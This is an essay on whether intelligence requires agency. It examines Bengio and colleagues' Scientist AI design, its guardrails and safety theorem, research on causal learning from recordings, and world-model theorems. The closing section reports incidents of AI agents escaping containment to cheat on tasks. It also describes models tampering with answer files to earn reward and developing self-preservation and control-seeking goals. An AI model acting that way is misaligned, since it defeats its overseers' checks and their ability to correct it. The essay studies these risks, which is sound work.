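Strawson's later work suggests a reply. As Seli (2017) explains in *Strawson's Case for Mental Passivity*, Strawson argued in 2003 that few mental events are actions. The exceptions are acts of will and "catalysis", or preparing the mind to receive thoughts. His main argument is that people don't intentionally control the results of their thinking, such as judgements and creative ideas. Someone trying to remember the capital of Australia can concentrate on the question but can't control whether "Canberra" comes to mind.

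This reply seems to answer only half of the objection, because catalysis is still an action. A long calculation requires a thinker to turn to the next step many times, each time depending on how the last step went. It would be odd to call a completely passive Weather Watcher stupid if good forecasts simply occurred to it. But this thought experiment is a more convincing case against the need for outward action than against the need to direct one's own thoughts.

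### Agency without intelligence

The philosopher Luciano Floridi argues instead for agency without intelligence, claiming in a 2023 article that AI has "liberated agency from intelligence". He calls systems like ChatGPT "intelligence-free agents" because, in his view, they can act successfully without needing to understand or reflect on anything. Maud van Lier quotes these claims in *Understanding Large Language Models through the Lens of Artificial Agency* (2023) and makes two replies.

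Van Lier first argues that ChatGPT doesn't produce meaningful text by itself. A person has to write a suitable prompt, check the result and correct it, all of which takes intelligence. Van Lier borrows the idea of a collaborative agent from the philosopher Sven Nyholm, who applied it to automated cars and weapons that work under human supervision. The person and the language model together form such an agent, which has intelligence because one of its parts is human.

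This described fairly how people used chat models in 2023, but it fits current agent systems less well because they need much less guidance. Van Lier also grants that the model itself can generate text without understanding it, which is much of what Floridi claimed.

Van Lier also replies that Floridi uses the word "agent" too broadly. In a 2004 article, Floridi and J. W. Sanders counted anything that initiates a change in its environment as an agent, and accepted that this definition doesn't distinguish a person from an earthquake. Van Lier argues that "agent" would then mean little more than "cause", and reserves the word for something whose actions can be "up to" it. Such an agent has stable habits that make it partly predictable, but it can always depart from them. Van Lier leaves open whether language models qualify, and asks, for example, whether a model can choose not to respond.

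A stronger reply is that if earthquakes are agents, agency existed without intelligence long before language models, so language models did not separate the two. Even if Floridi is right, he shows only that an agent needn't be intelligent. Showing that an intelligent thing needn't be an agent would require a system that is clearly intelligent and clearly not an agent.

### From boxed oracles to the Scientist AI

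The oracle, which only answers questions, was an early design for an intelligent system without agency. Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom examined it in a 2012 paper, *Thinking inside the box*. The design was meant to let people use an oracle's knowledge without letting it act on the world directly. Whether an oracle could compete with agents is a separate dispute.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes this early work as an attempt to contain a fully formed superintelligence. Containment restricts a system's actions but not its goals, so an oracle with goals could still pursue them through its answers. Bengio and colleagues therefore want to train the system inside the box so that it is highly unlikely to develop any preferences.

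Their earlier paper, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, divides agency into goal-directedness, intelligence and affordances (the actions open to a system), each of which is a matter of degree. Dangerous agency requires all three, so removing one should be enough to prevent most of the danger. The Scientist AI keeps intelligence but removes goal-directedness. It can also only output probabilities, which restricts its affordances as a precaution in case some goal-directedness returns.

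The same components help to sort the other cases:

| Case | Affordances | Goal-directedness | Intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weather Watcher | None outside its own mind | Hopes about the weather | High |
| Earthquake | Large effects, but no choices | None | None |
| Oracle with a goal | Answers | Present | High |
| Scientist AI, as designed | Probabilities | None | High |

On this account, intelligence is part of agency, so any agent must have some intelligence. But intelligence could exist without agency, because a part can exist without the whole.

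### What the Predictor learns

The July 2026 paper describes the design more formally. Its main part is the Predictor, a neural network that receives a statement y and some context x, and returns the probability that y is true given x. Training pushes this probability towards

Pₙ(y | x) = P₀(y | x, Dₙ)

Dₙ is a dataset of n records. P₀ is the prior, which gives the probability of each statement before the system has any data and is meant to favour simple explanations. Pₙ is the Bayesian posterior, the result of updating P₀ on Dₙ.

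The prior and the data together determine the ideal answer, so a perfect Predictor could not choose an answer based on the effects that answer would have. Bengio and colleagues call this honesty. An honest Predictor can still be wrong, for example because it has too little data.

Bengio and colleagues think that a language model may pick up human drives by learning to imitate what people write, so they want to label every record in the dataset as either a factual record or a communication act. A factual record contains a direct measurement, the output of a completed computation, or a proved statement. A communication act records that a particular source said something at a particular time. Most ordinary text would be labelled as communication acts.

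One of their examples comes from the Flat Earth Society, whose website stated in 2025 that the Earth constantly accelerates upwards. The dataset would record only that the website stated this. The claim itself would be a hypothesis, and the Predictor should give it a tiny probability because it conflicts with most of the other data. Similarly, if someone wrote "I would do anything to stay alive", the Predictor would have to explain why a person wrote that, rather than learn to write such sentences as its own.

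Outside mathematics and science, most data consist of things people said, so the Predictor might get little practice in judging what is true. The design therefore requires the system, during training, to consider the truth of each claim in the data as a possible explanation of why someone made it. For example, people often say that it is raining because it is raining. Bengio and colleagues expect facts like this to explain the data more compactly than a separate account of every speaker would, though they treat this as an assumption that researchers should test. It is plausible for the weather, but less so for subjects on which people mostly repeat each other.

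### Training that never rewards the effects of an answer

The training process must never reward, penalise or select a version of the Predictor because of what its answers would cause, which Bengio and colleagues call consequence-invariant training. The Predictor may still learn to forecast the effects of a new law, or even of its own answers.

Suppose developers have two versions of the Predictor that fit the dataset equally well, and they try both in public for a month. One version's forecasts come true more often. The developers must not choose that version on this basis, because its forecasts may have come true partly by influencing people. They are allowed to add the month's events to a later dataset and train a new Predictor to explain them. This rule excludes reinforcement learning that rewards results in the world. It also requires unusual restraint from developers, who normally keep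 whatever works best in use.

If a task requires agency, the scaffold has to supply it. The scaffold calls the Predictor and uses explicit rules that people can inspect to decide what to do with the answers. It may also take suggestions from a separate AI agent that is not fully trusted, using the Predictor as a guardrail to estimate the harm each suggestion could do. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of a scaffold that proposes installing a software patch. The Predictor forecasts the likely consequences, and written safety criteria determine whether the installation goes ahead, waits for further checks or human approval, or is replaced by a safer alternative.

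### One query, step by step

Suppose a health agency asks whether a new drug lowers blood pressure. The numbers below are invented, but the steps follow the 2026 design.

1. **Marking the records.** The system stores the blood-pressure readings from a trial as facts. It stores the manufacturer's press release, which announces that the drug works, as something the manufacturer said.
2. **A quick estimate.** The prior probability that the drug works is 0.5. The manufacturer would issue such a press release 90% of the time if the drug worked and 60% of the time if it didn't, so the release raises the probability only to 0.6. The trial readings are six times as likely if the drug works, which raises it to 0.9. The network wouldn't do these sums one at a time, but training should make its output close to their result.
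3. **A slower estimate.** A second learned component, the Explainer, proposes statements that might matter. Here it proposes that the manufacturer withheld an unfavourable trial. The Predictor gives this a probability of 0.25. It estimates that the drug works with probability 0.5 if there was such a trial and 0.9 if there wasn't. The average is 0.25 × 0.5 + 0.75 × 0.9 = 0.8.
4. **The guardrail.** The designers have named a harm to avoid, such as a wave of strokes among patients who give up older drugs. The Predictor estimates its probability as 0.002 if the system releases the answer and 0.001 if it doesn't.
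5. **Release or refusal.** The scaffold compares the two risks in log-odds, where the log-odds of a probability p are ln(p / (1 − p)). Releasing the answer raises the log-odds of harm by about 0.69. If the designers set the limit at 1, the agency receives the answer 0.8. If they set it at 0.5, the system returns no prediction.

The scaffold evaluates the effects of the answer only in the last two steps, after the Predictor has produced it. The guardrail can therefore withhold the 0.8 but can't replace it with a more convenient number.

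### What the safety theorem proves

Training is partly random, so the same procedure could produce many different Predictors, some of them dangerous. The theorem limits the chance of getting a dangerous one. A Predictor counts as dangerous if using it behind the guardrail would raise the log-odds of the named harm by more than a chosen amount, compared with never answering any query. The result is

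probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R

To define R, one sorts all possible Predictors into bands by training loss, which measures how far their answers are from the posterior. R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band before training, when the network's settings are random. C is the most that training can multiply this share within a band. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance of a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a million.

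The proof is short. It applies this limit to each band and adds up the results. The theorem assumes that some finite C exists, but a large enough C would still make the limit useless, so most of the safety case depends on the arguments that C and R are small.

The argument about R is that serious harm would take many coordinated errors. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a mental-health chatbot whose guardrail would have to wrongly approve 100 risky replies to each of 100 users. If 1% of the Predictors in a band made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They offer this number only to give a sense of scale, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. The number could still mislead, because a single fault, such as consistently underestimating slow psychological harm, could lead a Predictor to approve every one of those replies.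 Bengio and colleagues accept that such a systematic mistake would be dangerous, but expect it to conflict with other things the Predictor has to explain, so that training would tend to penalise it.

The argument about C is that nothing in consequence-invariant training systematically favours dangerous Predictors, so training could favour them only by accident. This is reasonable, though such accidents are hard to rule out in a large network. Nobody can calculate C or R directly. Researchers could refute a claim that R is small by finding many dangerous Predictors in one band, but failing to find them wouldn't prove it.

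The wider argument also assumes that nobody has rigged the prior or the data, and that the Predictor stays within the harm limit when people use it behind the guardrail. Even a perfect Predictor might exceed that limit, because many individually acceptable answers could add up to a large effect.

The theorem doesn't cover errors caused by too little data or computing power, or deliberate misuse of the Predictor, including malicious queries. It also doesn't cover groups of interacting Predictors or the safety of agents that people build on top of one.

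The 2026 paper specifies requirements for a system that nobody has yet built in full. For example, it defines what marking records must achieve but gives no complete algorithm for doing it. It also doesn't test whether a Predictor trained this way could match current language models. The Scientist AI proposal therefore argues in detail that intelligence without agency is possible but doesn't demonstrate it.

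### Is choosing what to think about already agency?

In the drug example, the answer fell from 0.9 to 0.8 because the Explainer generated the hypothesis that the manufacturer had withheld a trial. If it had generated an irrelevant hypothesis instead, the answer might have stayed at 0.9. Selecting which possibilities to consider looks a lot like what a Weather Watcher does when it directs its attention to a problem.

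Bengio and colleagues reply that the Explainer only makes the computation more efficient. With unlimited computing power, the Predictor could average over every relevant statement, and nothing would have to choose among them. This is a good answer to the claim that intelligence requires such choices in principle, but every real system has limited computing power and so has to choose.

Whether this makes the Explainer an agent depends on the definition of agency. It selects among options, and training improves its selections based on how much they help prediction, so it arguably has a little agency in the broad sense of choosing actions in pursuit of a goal. It has none by the stricter test in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, since it doesn't prefer one outcome in its environment to another. The stricter test is more useful for safety because it distinguishes a system that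 selects thoughts to improve its predictions from one that selects answers based on what people will do with them.

The objection still has some force. Difficult reasoning probably requires a system to direct its own thinking, and Bengio and colleagues seem to allow for this when they give "creative thought" as an example of something that might require agency from the scaffold. Someone could reasonably conclude that advanced intelligence requires only a limited kind of agency, over the system's own thinking.

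Choosing experiments raises a similar question. The 2025 paper explains how a Scientist AI could do this without running any:

1. It proposes a candidate experiment.
2. It samples theories that fit the existing data.
3. It predicts the result of the experiment under each theory.
4. It estimates how much the result would reduce the uncertainty about which theory is true.

An experiment helps to choose between theories only if they predict different results. People then carry out the informative experiments and add the results to the data. This weakens the argument that intelligence has to be learned by acting, because the system benefits from well-chosen experiments without carrying them out itself. Van Lier might say that the system and the scientists form a collaborative agent. That seems right, but the agency would then belong to the whole group, and the system could still understand the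 results without being an agent itself.

### Predictions that alter what they predict

Publishing a forecast can change the outcome. In the earlier example of an oracle that forecasts bank runs, customers caused a run 90% of the time after it forecast one and 30% of the time after it forecast calm. Suppose they panic whenever the published probability of a run is above 0.5. Then 0.9 and 0.3 are both correct forecasts, because whichever one the oracle publishes will match the actual chance of a run. An accurate predictor could apparently choose whether a run is likely.

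One solution in the 2025 paper is to ask the system what would happen if nobody saw its answer, for example because the system deleted it immediately. This removes the choice, but the answer may be wrong once people see it.

The 2026 paper instead treats publication as an intervention, meaning that the Predictor estimates what would happen if someone set the published forecast to a given value. A forecast q is consistent if

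q = Q(y | x, do(publish q))

where Q is the Predictor's estimate and "do" marks the intervention. In the bank example, the Predictor would find that both 0.9 and 0.3 are consistent. The scaffold would then choose between them by a written rule, such as preferring the forecast that makes the named harm less likely, and publish 0.3. If no forecast were consistent, because people always acted against it, the scaffold could publish the one that came closest.

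So the system as a whole does choose a forecast based on its effect. The design moves that choice out of the network, where it would be hard to see, and into code that people can inspect and debate. This improves safety, but an oracle whose answers affect events can't always avoid steering them and can at most leave the steering to someone else.

A trained network might still contain a hidden preference among consistent forecasts. Bengio and colleagues use an example to show how their formal version of consequence-invariance limits this. A marker moves one step at a time along a number line, and its chance of stepping right equals the published forecast as long as the forecast is between 0.25 and 0.75. Every forecast in that range is therefore correct, so a predictor with a preference for +5 could forecast mostly steps to the right when the marker is below +5 and mostly steps to the left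 when it is above.

A consequence-invariant Predictor couldn't do this, because its forecasts must be symmetric around 0. The probabilities it gives to a right-hand step at +3 and at −3 must add up to 1, but steering towards +5 might require 0.75 at both. It could still steer towards 0, since forecasts of 0.25 at +3 and 0.75 at −3 add up to 1. The paper acknowledges this gap. It also requires the symmetry only of the training process, because a partly trained Predictor will almost certainly make lopsided errors.

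### A predictor inside a loop

As with any other predictor, a user could turn a Scientist AI into an agent by repeatedly asking it what an agent would do next. Marking the records doesn't prevent this. A user could ask what a skilled hacker would probably write next, and an accurate Predictor should give a good answer, because this is a question about a communication act. Bengio and colleagues argue that, in principle, a user could recover a language model's next-word predictions from the Predictor in a similar way.

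The Predictor's lack of memory between queries wouldn't stop the loop either, because the scaffold could store the history, as it does for the stateless model in Codex. Bengio and colleagues accept that a whole system may be an agent even if its Predictor isn't. In the 2025 paper, they propose using another copy of the Scientist AI to block dangerous questions and answers, and note that a guardrail has to be at least as capable as the agent it guards. Someone who wanted an unrestricted agent could leave the guardrail out, so they also call for laws and international agreements.

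This is a serious problem for safety, but it doesn't show that intelligence requires agency, and it may even suggest the opposite. The loop could be a few lines of code that contain no knowledge of medicine, law or computers. If adding those lines to a Predictor produced a capable agent, most of the knowledge and reasoning must have been in the Predictor already. Someone who thinks agency is necessary could reply that the loop adds the chance to try an answer and find out that it was wrong, which the Predictor lacked.

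## Can cause and effect be learned without acting?

A program can predict events accurately and still be wrong about what would happen if somebody changed something. Observing a variable can give different results from setting it, which researchers call an intervention. If a system can learn the effects of interventions only by making them, a system that only reads or watches will always lack part of what people mean by understanding the world. This would be a stronger argument for learning by acting than the kitten experiment or the abstraction barrier, because it rests on probability theory.

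### Why observing differs from intervening

Suppose a hospital has 100 patients with a mild case of a disease and 100 with a severe case. A drug for the disease has no effect, and 90% of mild patients and 30% of severe patients recover with or without it. The doctors don't know this, and they give the drug only to the mild patients. In a trial, researchers would instead toss a coin to decide whether each patient gets the drug, so the treated and untreated groups would each have about 50 mild and 50 severe cases.

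| Who decides | With the drug | Without the drug |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 100 mild: 90 recover (90%) | 100 severe: 30 recover (30%) |
| A coin | 50 mild, 50 severe: 45 + 15 = 60 recover (60%) | 50 mild, 50 severe: 45 + 15 = 60 recover (60%) |

In the hospital's records, patients recover three times as often with the drug as without it. This is an accurate forecast as long as the doctors choose patients as before, in which case 90% of those who get the drug will recover. If the hospital started giving the drug to everyone, only 60% would recover. In symbols, P(recovery | drug) = 0.9, but P(recovery | do(drug)) = 0.6. The two differ because severity is a confounder, meaning that it affects both who gets the drug and who recovers.

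An observer can sometimes work out the second number from records. If the records listed severity, and the doctors had treated some mild and some severe patients, the observer could compare treated and untreated patients of the same severity. The drug would make no difference in either comparison, and weighting the two recovery rates by the share of patients gives 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.6. In this hospital no severe patient gets the drug, so the observer can't learn its effect on them from the records, even if the records list severity.

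A lucky accident can also let an observer learn cause and effect without an experiment. Suppose the doctors wanted to treat everyone, but the pharmacy ran out of the drug every other week. The patients who went without it would be as ill on average as the rest, and the records would show 60% recovery in both groups. The learner needs data in which something unrelated to severity determined who got the drug, but it doesn't have to control who gets the drug itself.

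### How a sequence model can mislead itself

The difference matters a lot when a predictor starts to act. A sequence model, such as a language model, predicts the next item in a sequence. A simple way to build an agent is to train a sequence model on recordings of an expert, then have the agent do whatever the model predicts the expert would do. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) shows that this can fail even if the model predicts the expert perfectly.

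Their smallest example has two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. The model is trained on recordings of which box the expert opened and what was inside, but not what the expert knew beforehand. It correctly learns that the expert opens each box half the time and always finds the prize. When the model has to choose for itself, it picks a box at random and then predicts a prize with certainty, although the correct probability is 1/2.

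The model has treated its own action as evidence about something that was settled before it acted, an error that Ortega and colleagues call self-delusion. A model trained on the hospital's records without information about severity could make the same error. It would give the drug to a random half of the patients and predict that 90% of this group would recover, when only 60% would.

Self-delusion can also stop a model from learning from its mistakes. In another example, the model has to find the best of five slot-machine arms. The best arm pays out 75% of the time and each of the others 25%. The recorded expert pulls the best arm 60% of the time and each of the others 10%.

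Suppose the model pulls arm 3 and gets nothing. This result should cut the odds that arm 3 is the best, compared with any other arm, to a third of what they were. But the model also treats the pull as if the expert had made it, and the expert is six times as likely to pull an arm if it is the best. The odds are therefore multiplied by 6 × 1/3 = 2, so they double after a failure. In three sample runs of 20 rounds, this model settled on a wrong arm twice. In one of those two runs, it pulled arm 3 in 19 rounds and won only five times. A version that treated its pulls as interventions explored more and found the best arm in all three runs.

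The remedy is to learn from the effects of one's actions but not from the fact that one chose them. If the model has the right causal structure, this only requires leaving one term out of the calculation, the probability that the expert would have taken that action. To train a neural network to do the equivalent, Ortega and colleagues propose "counterfactual teaching":

1. The model predicts what the expert would do and draws its own action from that prediction.
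2. The expert, who knows the hidden fact, reveals what they would have done.
3. Training raises the probability that the model gives to the expert's action.
4. The episode continues from the model's action, so the model's next input includes what that action led to.

This requires an expert who is available during training. Recordings alone generally aren't enough, however many there are, because if the model picks an action the expert didn't take, the recording doesn't show what would have happened next. Another recording in which the expert did take that action doesn't help either, since the hidden fact may have been different that time.

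Chat models can have this problem too, because each word a model outputs becomes part of its input. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that guesses "Maxwell" when it has no information about who wrote a research paper. People who name an author usually know who it was, so the model may continue as if Maxwell were the author. According to Ortega and colleagues, the problem is small when the conversation already contains enough information about the hidden fact.

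Douglas and colleagues argue that a larger model with more of the same data would still have this fault, because the model already predicts its data correctly. Retraining the model on its own actions does help. They trained a small model on games in which experts opened a 15-switch padlock. Ten switches had the same correct setting in every game and five varied, but the experts always knew the code. The model therefore predicted success after its own guesses too. Retraining on its own attempts, with the failures marked, reduced a measure of this delusion from 1.39 to 0.18. The rate at which it opened the lock hardly changed (16.3% before, 17.1% after), so the retraining mostly corrected its predictions about itself.

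Douglas and colleagues describe a related fault. In a game of three rounds, a player who plays three diamonds always wins, a player who starts with a heart wins half the time, and everyone else loses. The players in the training data choose at random, so only a quarter of those who start with a diamond win. If a user asks a perfect predictor for the first move of a winning game, it answers "heart" two thirds of the time. It would play the last two rounds perfectly after starting with a diamond, but its first move reflects how badly the average player would continue.

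These results show that a good predictor of experts isn't automatically a good agent, but they are weaker evidence that a predictor can't understand causes. The model with the two boxes fails because it doesn't represent the possibility that the expert had information it lacks. Ortega and colleagues conclude that a system learning from recordings has to propose hidden factors that would explain the expert's choices, but they didn't know how to build this into training. The Scientist AI's Predictor is one attempt at something similar, since it has to explain why people said what they said.

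### Learning to experiment from recordings

In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) tested whether a system could learn how to run experiments by studying other people's. Their systems learned only by imitating recordings and first acted for themselves when the researchers evaluated them.

In the main task, five variables, A to E, affect one another according to a hidden graph that changes in every episode. The system has five steps to set variables high or low and observe the results. It then has to make one particular variable as large as possible. The recordings came from a programmed expert that set each variable in turn, worked out the graph and took the best action. In the training graphs, D never affected E, even indirectly. In the test graphs, the strongest influence on E ran through D, and the system had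 to maximise E.

The system earned close to the highest possible reward. Its choices were closer to the best ones than to those of four simpler rules, such as repeating the action that had produced the highest value or setting the variable most strongly correlated with the target. In a version with ten variables, a cue marked five as relevant, and the system learned to experiment on exactly those five even when the recordings had never included that combination.

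The system's success depended on being able to intervene during the test. Systems that could only observe samples from each new graph did much worse. Success also depended on the variety of the recordings. When the system was trained on 428 graph structures instead of 1,277, it handled new graphs less well, and with 195 it did poorly.

Lampinen and colleagues also tested Chinchilla, a language model trained only to predict text. The model had to change one feature of an object at a time to find out whether colour, shape or texture earned a reward. It received four example games in which only two of the features ever mattered, followed by a game in which the third did. It succeeded only when the examples included explanations or step-by-step reasoning, such as a note concluding that the reward did not depend on colour.

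This is compatible with the finding about self-delusion, because the expert with the two boxes had information that the recordings left out, while the expert here learned everything from experiments that were fully recorded. A system can therefore learn how to experiment without experimenting itself, at least if its data contain good examples. Somebody still has to intervene to learn how a new set of variables works, but as with the Scientist AI, it needn't be the system itself. The graphs were also small and had no loops, and Lampinen and colleagues expect systems that train by acting to develop more robust strategies.

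More recent work suggests that language models are still worse at choosing experiments than at interpreting them. *Causal Discovery Bench* (Shen, 2026) gave language-model agents simulated systems with no meaningful labels, so that remembered facts wouldn't help. The agents had to design experiments with limited resources and decide when to stop. Of the errors that Shen could attribute to a stage of the work, experiment design accounted for 94.4% in systems with linear causal relationships and 84.5% in nonlinear ones.

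*Active Causal Discovery Benchmark* (Deb, Shah and Krishnan, 2026) limited the number of interventions agents could make and scored how well they recovered the causal arrows between variables, with a penalty for false arrows. A classical algorithm with a simple rule for choosing interventions scored 42.7%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 31.7% and GPT-5.4 scored 22.9%. Random graphs scored 23.6%, so guessing does fairly well on this test. Deb and colleagues therefore present the scores as a way to check their benchmark, not to judge the models, which are no longer the newest. Current language models also receive some training by trial and error, so neither test shows what passive learning alone can achieve.

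### Text that records other people's experiments

The computer scientist Judea Pearl divides causal reasoning into three levels: association (what tends to go together), intervention (what would happen if someone acted) and counterfactuals (what would have happened if someone had acted differently). In a passage that Lampinen and colleagues quote, Pearl argues that a system that only optimises some property of its observed data stays at the first level, however sophisticated it is.

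This seems right about the hospital's records. But a language model might instead read the report of the trial, which states that researchers assigned patients by coin toss and that 60% recovered in each group. The model would then learn the result of an intervention just by reading. Lampinen and colleagues point out that the data in a scientific paper don't become observational just because we didn't write the paper. They add that text often explains results as well as reporting them, and these explanations may supply the reference to the outside world that Pearl thinks is missing.

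Text also states many causal claims outright. According to *Active Causal Experimentalist (ACE)* (2026), a model trained on scientific writing learns patterns in how people describe causes, and these patterns reflect real causes because the writers understood those causes. The paper cites tests in which GPT-4 did substantially better than chance at identifying which of two variables affects the other.

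Critics call such models "causal parrots", which repeat causal facts but cannot discover them. *CausaLab* (2026) tests whether agents can discover mechanisms through experiments, because success with familiar facts may come from memory. The Chinchilla result is some evidence against the strongest form of the criticism, since the model applied a method of discovery to a feature that had never mattered in its examples. But the task was simple, and the examples spelled out the method.

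A more basic limit on reading is that somebody must have done the relevant experiment and reported it. If all the evidence about a new drug came from hospitals that treated only mild cases, reading could not reveal whether it worked. Text also mixes trial results with mistaken conclusions from records like the hospital's, and a reader has to tell them apart.

Someone therefore often has to act to discover a cause, but others can then learn about it without acting. Language models depend on the agency of human experimenters, as a defender of learning by acting could point out, but so do people. Most people who know that smoking causes lung cancer have never run a study.

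### Why a general agent must contain a world model

The reverse question is whether a system can act well without learning how its environment works. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that it could, because the world is its own best model. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that it can't if it succeeds at a wide enough range of goals. Their result uses the following definitions:

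- The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent observes which one it is in. Each action a in state s leads to state s′ with a fixed probability P. There are at least two actions, and the agent can get from any state to any other.
- A world model is an approximation of these probabilities.
- A goal-conditioned policy takes a goal and the history so far and returns the next action.
- A goal is a sequence of subgoals, or a choice between sequences. For example, a maintenance robot may have to complete the steps of a repair in order, or else find an engineer and report the fault. The depth n is the number of subgoals in the longest sequence.
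- The regret bound δ limits how far the agent falls short. For every goal up to depth n, its chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times that of the best possible policy. If δ is 0.1 and the best policy would succeed 80% of the time, the agent must succeed at least 72% of the time.

The proof shows how to recover the probabilities from the agent's choices. Suppose a robot picks up a glass in 70% of attempts, and we want to learn this number from its policy.

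1. We give the robot an either-or goal: attempt the pick-up ten times, and either succeed at most k times or succeed more than k times. Its first move, left or right, commits it to one of the two.
2. A capable robot commits to the likelier one. If k is 6, it goes right, because the chance of more than six successes is 65%. If k is 7, it goes left, because the chance of at most seven is 62%.
3. We try every k from 0 to 10 and note where the choice switches. Here it switches between 6 and 7, which means that the median number of successes is 7 and the probability is about 0.7.
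4. We do the same for every combination of state, action and next state.

Only the first moves matter, so we don't need to look inside the robot or watch it pick up a glass. An imperfect robot may switch a little too early or too late, and more attempts give a finer estimate. If P̂ is the estimate, the theorem guarantees that

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For P = 0.7 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.07 at depth 101 and 0.007 at depth 10,001. Even if δ is 0.9, which means the agent may have only a tenth of the best possible chance of success, the error at depth 10,001 is at most about 0.02. An agent that achieves very long goals even occasionally must therefore contain an accurate model. The model can still be badly wrong about rare events, because even a small error can be large compared with a tiny probability.

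An agent with only immediate goals doesn't need a world model. To get through a door on its next move, a robot needs to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely it is to work. Richens and colleagues prove that nobody could recover these probabilities from such an agent's choices, even if the agent were perfect.

They also tried the method on simulated agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. These agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption. The average error of the recovered model still fell as the agents learned to achieve longer goals.

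The theorem shows that a policy contains this information, but not that the agent uses it to plan or knows anything in a richer sense.

### Extensions to chance and partial observation

The original theorem allows chance in the environment but assumes that the agent never chooses at random and always observes the true state. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, removes both assumptions. For agents that choose at random, the method uses which side of each either-or goal the agent favours. This requires δ to be below 1/2, because an agent that always chose by coin toss would have at least half the best possible chance of success, but its choices would reveal nothing. Cifuentes also shows that for agents that don't randomise, goals with only two alternative sequences are enough, and the error then shrinks roughly as log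 n / n instead of 1/√n.

The result about partial observation is weaker than it sounds. It applies even if every state looks the same to the agent, because the agent can move at random until it reaches the states it needs. Only the first move, a bet on which alternative is more likely, requires knowledge. The goals refer to the true states, so the agent can achieve a goal without being able to tell. Cifuentes acknowledges that if the goals referred to observations instead, an agent could be optimal without such knowledge, and that a penalty for slowness might make the result false.

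Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, obtains a more intuitive result that requires good performance only on average. The agent's goals are bets on what it will observe after a given series of actions. Suppose a robot faces a closed door that it locked earlier in one case and left unlocked in another. If its memory is identical in both cases, it will make the same bet on whether the door opens, and will probably lose in one of them. Doing well on such bets therefore requires a memory that distinguishes the cases. Bets at varying odds also reveal the exact probabilities in the agent's model, which these bets generally don't.

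Nayebi also shows that this kind of success requires approximately correct information about the effects of the agent's actions, Pearl's second level, but not counterfactual knowledge, the third. In the drug trial, if 60% of patients recover with the drug and 60% without it, the drug may do nothing, or it may cure the 40% of patients who would otherwise have stayed ill and prevent the recovery of another 40%. An agent could make the best possible choice about whether to treat the next patient without knowing which is true.

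### Why the theorem doesn't run in reverse

The theorem proves that broad success at goals implies a world model. It doesn't follow that a world model requires goals, just as a person can know two languages, as every good translator must, without translating. Richens and colleagues themselves describe passive oracles as "essentially world models".

The details of the proof suggest that its result depends little on the agent having goals. Each either-or goal is a forecasting question, and the agent answers it with its first move. This is explicit in Nayebi's version, where the agent places its bet through a separate signal that has no effect on the environment. A predictor that output 0.7 as the probability that the robot will pick up the glass would have the same information without preferring any outcome.

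Someone who thinks agency matters can still draw the weaker conclusion that training a system on many long goals is a good way to make it learn how its environment works, if it can succeed at them only by learning this. That is a reason to expect capable agents to have world models, but not to expect that only agents will.

A predictor does need suitable data. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) distinguishes models that learn regularities from passive observations, such as videos, from models that learn how an environment responds to actions. The second kind needs data that include actions, but those actions can be taken by another system. The agents in Richens and colleagues' experiment learned from sequences of random actions, which avoid confounding for the same reason that assigning patients by coin toss does in a drug trial. A system with no goals could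 have learned the same probabilities from the same sequences.

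## Do language models have goals of their own?

Large language models are the broadest systems that anyone has offered as examples of intelligence without agency. If capable chat models already pursue goals, they don't count as examples. People who think a system can be intelligent without being an agent would then have to rely on narrow programs, such as the one that predicts protein structures, and on designs that nobody has fully built, such as the Scientist AI.

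A goal "of its own" could mean one rooted in self-maintenance, as Jaeger requires, or one that training leaves in a model's weights and that no prompt states. When a programmer asks an agent system to fix a delivery charge, the goal comes from the programmer's message. If the model also tends to flatter the programmer regardless of the message, that tendency comes from its training. The tendency counts as a goal under Bengio and colleagues' strict test if the model prefers one outcome in its environment to another, all else being equal.

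### What each stage of training could leave behind

In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (September 2026), Bengio examines what caused recent incidents in which AI agents escaped their containment to cheat on tasks. He writes that such systems "seek" or "try" things as shorthand for a mechanism, as when people say that a plant seeks sunlight. After training by trial and error, a system behaves as if it were pursuing whatever the training rewarded, and his argument does not require the system to experience anything.

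Developers first train a model to imitate text. Its predictions can't change the next word of a document that already exists, so this training can't reward a prediction for its effects. By the strict test, imitation alone should leave the model without a goal. But people wrote the text to pursue their own goals, and Bengio points out that the patterns a model learns carry those goals. A model given the opening of a sales letter will probably continue it persuasively. It will continue a complaint about the same product just as readily, so neither goal belongs to the model as a whole.

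Reinforcement learning on checkable answers, such as solutions to mathematical problems, teaches a model to reason in writing before it answers. The model arguably acquires the goal of being right, but only in a limited sense. The correct answer doesn't depend on what the model writes, so the training rewards the model for finding something out, not for changing anything. This no longer holds if the model can interfere with the checking, for example by editing the file of correct answers. It would then earn the same reward for altering an answer as for finding it.

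Training on tasks with tools is a clearer source of goals, because developers reward the model for what its actions bring about. A model trained to repair thousands of programs should tend to take whatever steps make all the tests pass. The prompt determines which program to repair, so the model probably learns a general tendency to finish assigned tasks. Bengio thinks this can lead to goals that nobody specified. Staying in operation, learning about the world and gaining control over it are useful for almost any task, so a system that searches well for ways to succeed may pursue them. Imitating human writing may reinforce this, because self-preservation is a common theme in it.

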